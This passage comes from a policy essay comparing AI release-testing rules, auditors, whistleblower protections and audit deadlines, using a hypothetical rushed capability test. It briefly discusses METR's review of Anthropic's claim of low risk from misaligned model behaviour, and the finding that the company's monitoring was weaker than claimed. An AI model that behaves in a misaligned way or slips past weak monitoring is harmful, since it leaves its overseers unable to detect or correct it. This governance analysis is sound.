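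The Accord has no legal force. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of its text, in which each company promises four layers of protection. The company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The signatories added that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

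### What the rules require before a release

| | Minimum evaluation window | Plan fixed in advance | Test of the final checkpoint | Separated evaluators | Body able to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | No; 20 business days is an example | Risk levels only | Not expressly; a full assessment must come before launch | One route to compliance | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
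| SB 53 | No | Thresholds only | No | No; the company describes its own governance | No |
| RAISE Act | No | Thresholds only | No | No; the company describes its own governance | No |
| SB 315 | No | Thresholds only | No | An outside auditor, but no rule for evaluators | No |
| Accord | No | No | No | An internal team and an outside auditor | A board committee oversees repairs, with no stated power to stop a release |

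None of the five would clearly have stopped the hypothetical company from launching on 30 June with 12 of its 60 attempts done. The EU comes closest. Measure 4.2 of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a developer go ahead only after determining that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until it has added protections and reassessed the risks. The developer decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, but it must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation. The hypothetical company would have to explain why its margin was wide enough after only 12 attempts.

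The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The state laws do help when a company calls a release something else. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so labeling a release "experimental" doesn't change whether it counts as deployment. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*, the law requires a public report before a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. Late training that substantially changed a model would therefore require a new report, but the report wouldn't have to show that evaluators had repeated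 their tests on the final checkpoint.

The closest thing to a minimum window in the United States is an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. Thirty days include about 21 weekdays, so government testers could get roughly as much time as in the Code's example. But participation is voluntary, and Newsday (2026) describes the vetting as lasting "up to a month", which makes a month the maximum. Trump had postponed the signing because he was worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

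### How a law can enforce a company's own promises

The three states don't write a testing procedure for developers. They require each large developer to write one and then hold it to what it wrote. In California this works as follows:

1. The developer writes a framework covering listed subjects, such as how it sets danger thresholds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it reviews the results when deciding on a release.
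2. It publishes the framework on its website.
3. It must follow the framework. A promise that was voluntary in 2025 is now a legal duty.
4. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has followed the framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.
5. If it breaks any of these rules, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

If the hypothetical company launches after 12 attempts when its framework requires 60, it has broken the law. Publishing a statement that testing was complete would probably be a second violation. A prosecutor doesn't need to show that the model was dangerous or that 60 was the right number.

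The weakness is that companies still write their own rules. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company could apparently still switch to "sufficient testing" the day before launch and not publish the change until late July. The Code is somewhat stricter. Developers must send every update to the AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why. The Code also requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art", so a developer can't reduce it to a few vague sentences and still comply. But the Code doesn't expressly ban weakening a framework while a release is pending.

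A dispute over OpenAI shows how much depends on the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks, and the group read the company's framework as requiring additional protection against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the protection only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Because of the law, the ambiguity may decide whether OpenAI owes a penalty, not just whether it kept its word.

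Enforcement could make frameworks vaguer, because a company that promises 60 attempts takes a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate" testing avoids, and lawyers will quickly notice the difference. But enforcement also makes it risky to publish a promise and then ignore it. A company that weakens its framework has to do so in public, where its staff and customers can ask why.

The state penalties are small. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, which takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. If launching a week early were worth $20 million, even a guaranteed $1 million fine wouldn't change the decision. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity and demands for documents, which may deter a company more than the fine does. The EU's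 maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, enough to matter to a company of any size.

### A report that arrives after the launch

Even the EU's rules don't require anyone to approve a model before release. A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, so the Office may first see the evidence on launch day.

It may even have to wait, because the Code lets a developer acting in good faith send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late. For a launch on Tuesday 30 June, the full report could arrive as late as 21 July.

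The interim report must give the developer's justification for calling the risks acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the developer decided to proceed. It must also describe any developments that change the wider picture of severe risks, such as a new way of making models more capable. It doesn't have to include the test results, the time and resources that evaluators had, or the reports of outside evaluators, so the AI Office can have the developer's conclusion for three weeks without most of the evidence for it.

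Some of the missing evidence could help find hurried work. The full report must include at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant evaluation. In the hypothetical test, 18 of the first 30 attempts ran on a network with an expired certificate. If the company reported all 30 as genuine failures, five transcripts drawn at random would include at least one of those 18 more than 99% of the time. Someone at the AI Office would still have to read the transcripts closely enough to notice the fault, and by then customers might have had the model for three weeks.

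The provision is still a reasonable compromise. Writing a long report takes staff away from testing, and a company that had to finish both by launch day might cut the testing. The delay applies only to the report, since the assessment must be complete. A better version would require the interim report to include a one-page list of planned tests, completed tests and known faults, which a team that has finished its assessment could write in an hour.

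### Following the procedure and reaching the right conclusion

An outside auditor can check whether a company did what it promised or whether its conclusion about risk is sound. In the hypothetical case, a compliance auditor counts the attempts, confirms that the approved version of the model took the test, and looks for signatures. A reviewer of the conclusion asks whether 60 failures at 50 million tokens show that the model can't break into a network. If the simulated network was much harder than real ones, the reviewer should reject that conclusion even though the company passed the compliance audit.

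Most of the legal requirements concern compliance. Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois duty as an annual compliance audit. The Accord's auditors will assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", which doesn't establish whether those controls are sufficient. The Code requires signatories, at least every 12 months, to assess whether their framework is adequate for the risks and to list every instance in which they didn't follow it. But signatories do this assessment themselves, with outside assurance "as appropriate".

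Anthropic has promised an outside review of its procedures about once a year, but a list of violations may not show which ones weakened the evaluations. In its own review in October 2024, the company reported that it had finished its tests three days late and had replaced placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with better ones, when the policy arguably required it to amend the policy first. It said both departures improved the evaluations. It had also omitted some basic elicitation and, in another area, hadn't designed its tests to establish a safety margin that the policy called for. It said these two lapses left gaps in the evidence. A compliance auditor would record all four as departures from the rules. The company concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

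METR's October 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

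A compliance audit could have missed all of this, because Anthropic may have followed every step in its policy and still written a report that didn't support its confidence. METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. A model that is safe mainly because it lacks ability stops being safe when it improves, and only capability evaluations can show whether it still lacks that ability. If hurried evaluators underestimate the next model, the strongest remaining argument for low risk will be wrong, and readers won't be able to tell from a report written in the same way.

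Reviews of this kind are slow. METR published its findings on 20 October, about three months after the date Anthropic's claim described, and had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September. Compliance audits are easier to finish on time and to repeat, and they need fewer people with rare technical skills. They are useful for checking whether planned tests took place, but they are misleading when a company presents a clean compliance audit as evidence that its model is safe.

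### Who may act as the auditor

The Accord doesn't define independence. Avani Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the text doesn't settle who is qualified to make the assessments or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules, but her criticism is fair. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine a narrow part of them, and then issue a favourable report. Both the company and the firm could say they had kept to the Accord.

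The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a stricter standard for evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators should have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should use several evaluation organizations and let them report where they disagree. These conditions would rule out the firm in Desai's example, but they are recommendations, and the Accord doesn't refer to them.

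Before passing SB 315, Illinois legislators dealt with part of the problem by adding provisions on auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of trade secrets. The Code also protects evaluators who test a model once it is on sale. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators legally or technically for their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as those on user data and responsible disclosure. Signatories also normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. METR was in a weaker position with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block some of its conclusions indefinitely. But the Code's protection covers work done after release, when a launch date no longer limits testing.

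### Employees who report a violation

Auditors usually see only what a company shows them, so they may never learn that a manager told a team to stop testing early. An employee can report this to the auditors or the authorities if the law makes it safe to do so.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include most in-house capability evaluators. Their employer may not punish them for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act on it. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform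 officers and directors every quarter.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers rushed testing poorly. An evaluator who sees her company stop at 12 attempts can report a violation if the company promised 60 in its framework. If it promised only "sufficient testing", she may have no violation to report. She would then need grounds to believe that the model posed a specific danger, but nobody knows whether it does when the testing is unfinished. Vague frameworks therefore weaken the whistleblower rules as well as the duty to test. SB 53 also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, to whom OpenAI's testers complained in 2024 and 2025.

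Other laws fill some of the gaps. General whistleblower statutes in California, New York and Illinois protect employees who report a violation of law to the authorities. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and under certain conditions it protects people who go public, for instance after the authorities have failed to act. But the directive doesn't apply in the United States or Britain, where many evaluators work.

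A company can go further than the law. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded its internal policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and published the new version in March. Employees can now ask informally whether something might be a violation before making a report. This would help the evaluator with the unfinished test, who may be unsure whether 12 attempts count as "sufficient". But the answer would come from inside the company, and she might hesitate to ask if she had seen colleagues lose their jobs.

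### Does an audit bring its own deadline?

Adding more deadlines seems unwise if deadlines damage safety work. Evaluators can't read transcripts while they gather documents for an auditor, and an auditor with a fixed reporting date may hurry just as an evaluator does. Anthropic's old three-month testing interval shows that a deadline meant to improve safety can lower quality.

The Accord is a good test of this objection, since its signatories have now agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

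| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

The White House published these dates on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks, including Christmas, to hire an auditor. They had known since 29 September that they would need one, so they had about three months in all. But six companies are looking for auditors at once, and few organizations are qualified.

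The Accord sets no date for finishing the audit, but the deadline for signing the contract may rush the negotiations. That could be worse than a rushed audit, because the contract determines which models the auditor can examine, whether it can see unredacted test results, and whether it can publish findings that the company dislikes. A company that signs a weak contract on 30 December has met its commitment, and the auditor may have to work under those terms for years.

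A board committee that meets on 31 January to review compliance may have no findings yet from an outside auditor who started a month earlier. It would then rely on the company's own account, which the auditor was supposed to check. But if the audit has no finishing date, the company can put off unwelcome findings indefinitely.

The objection is weaker against the annual audits in Illinois. Their schedule doesn't depend on a launch, the first ones aren't due until 2028, and auditors can collect records throughout the year. Companies should also need less time to prepare if they already keep a dated test plan and a log of changes. Developers that follow the Code must already track their key safety decisions, and must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

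An audit rule can avoid most of the harm by setting a start date, a minimum duration, and a later date for publishing whatever the auditor has found. Under the Accord, for example, the companies could agree that auditors will start by 1 March, have full access for at least eight weeks, and publish by the end of June, listing anything they didn't have time to examine.
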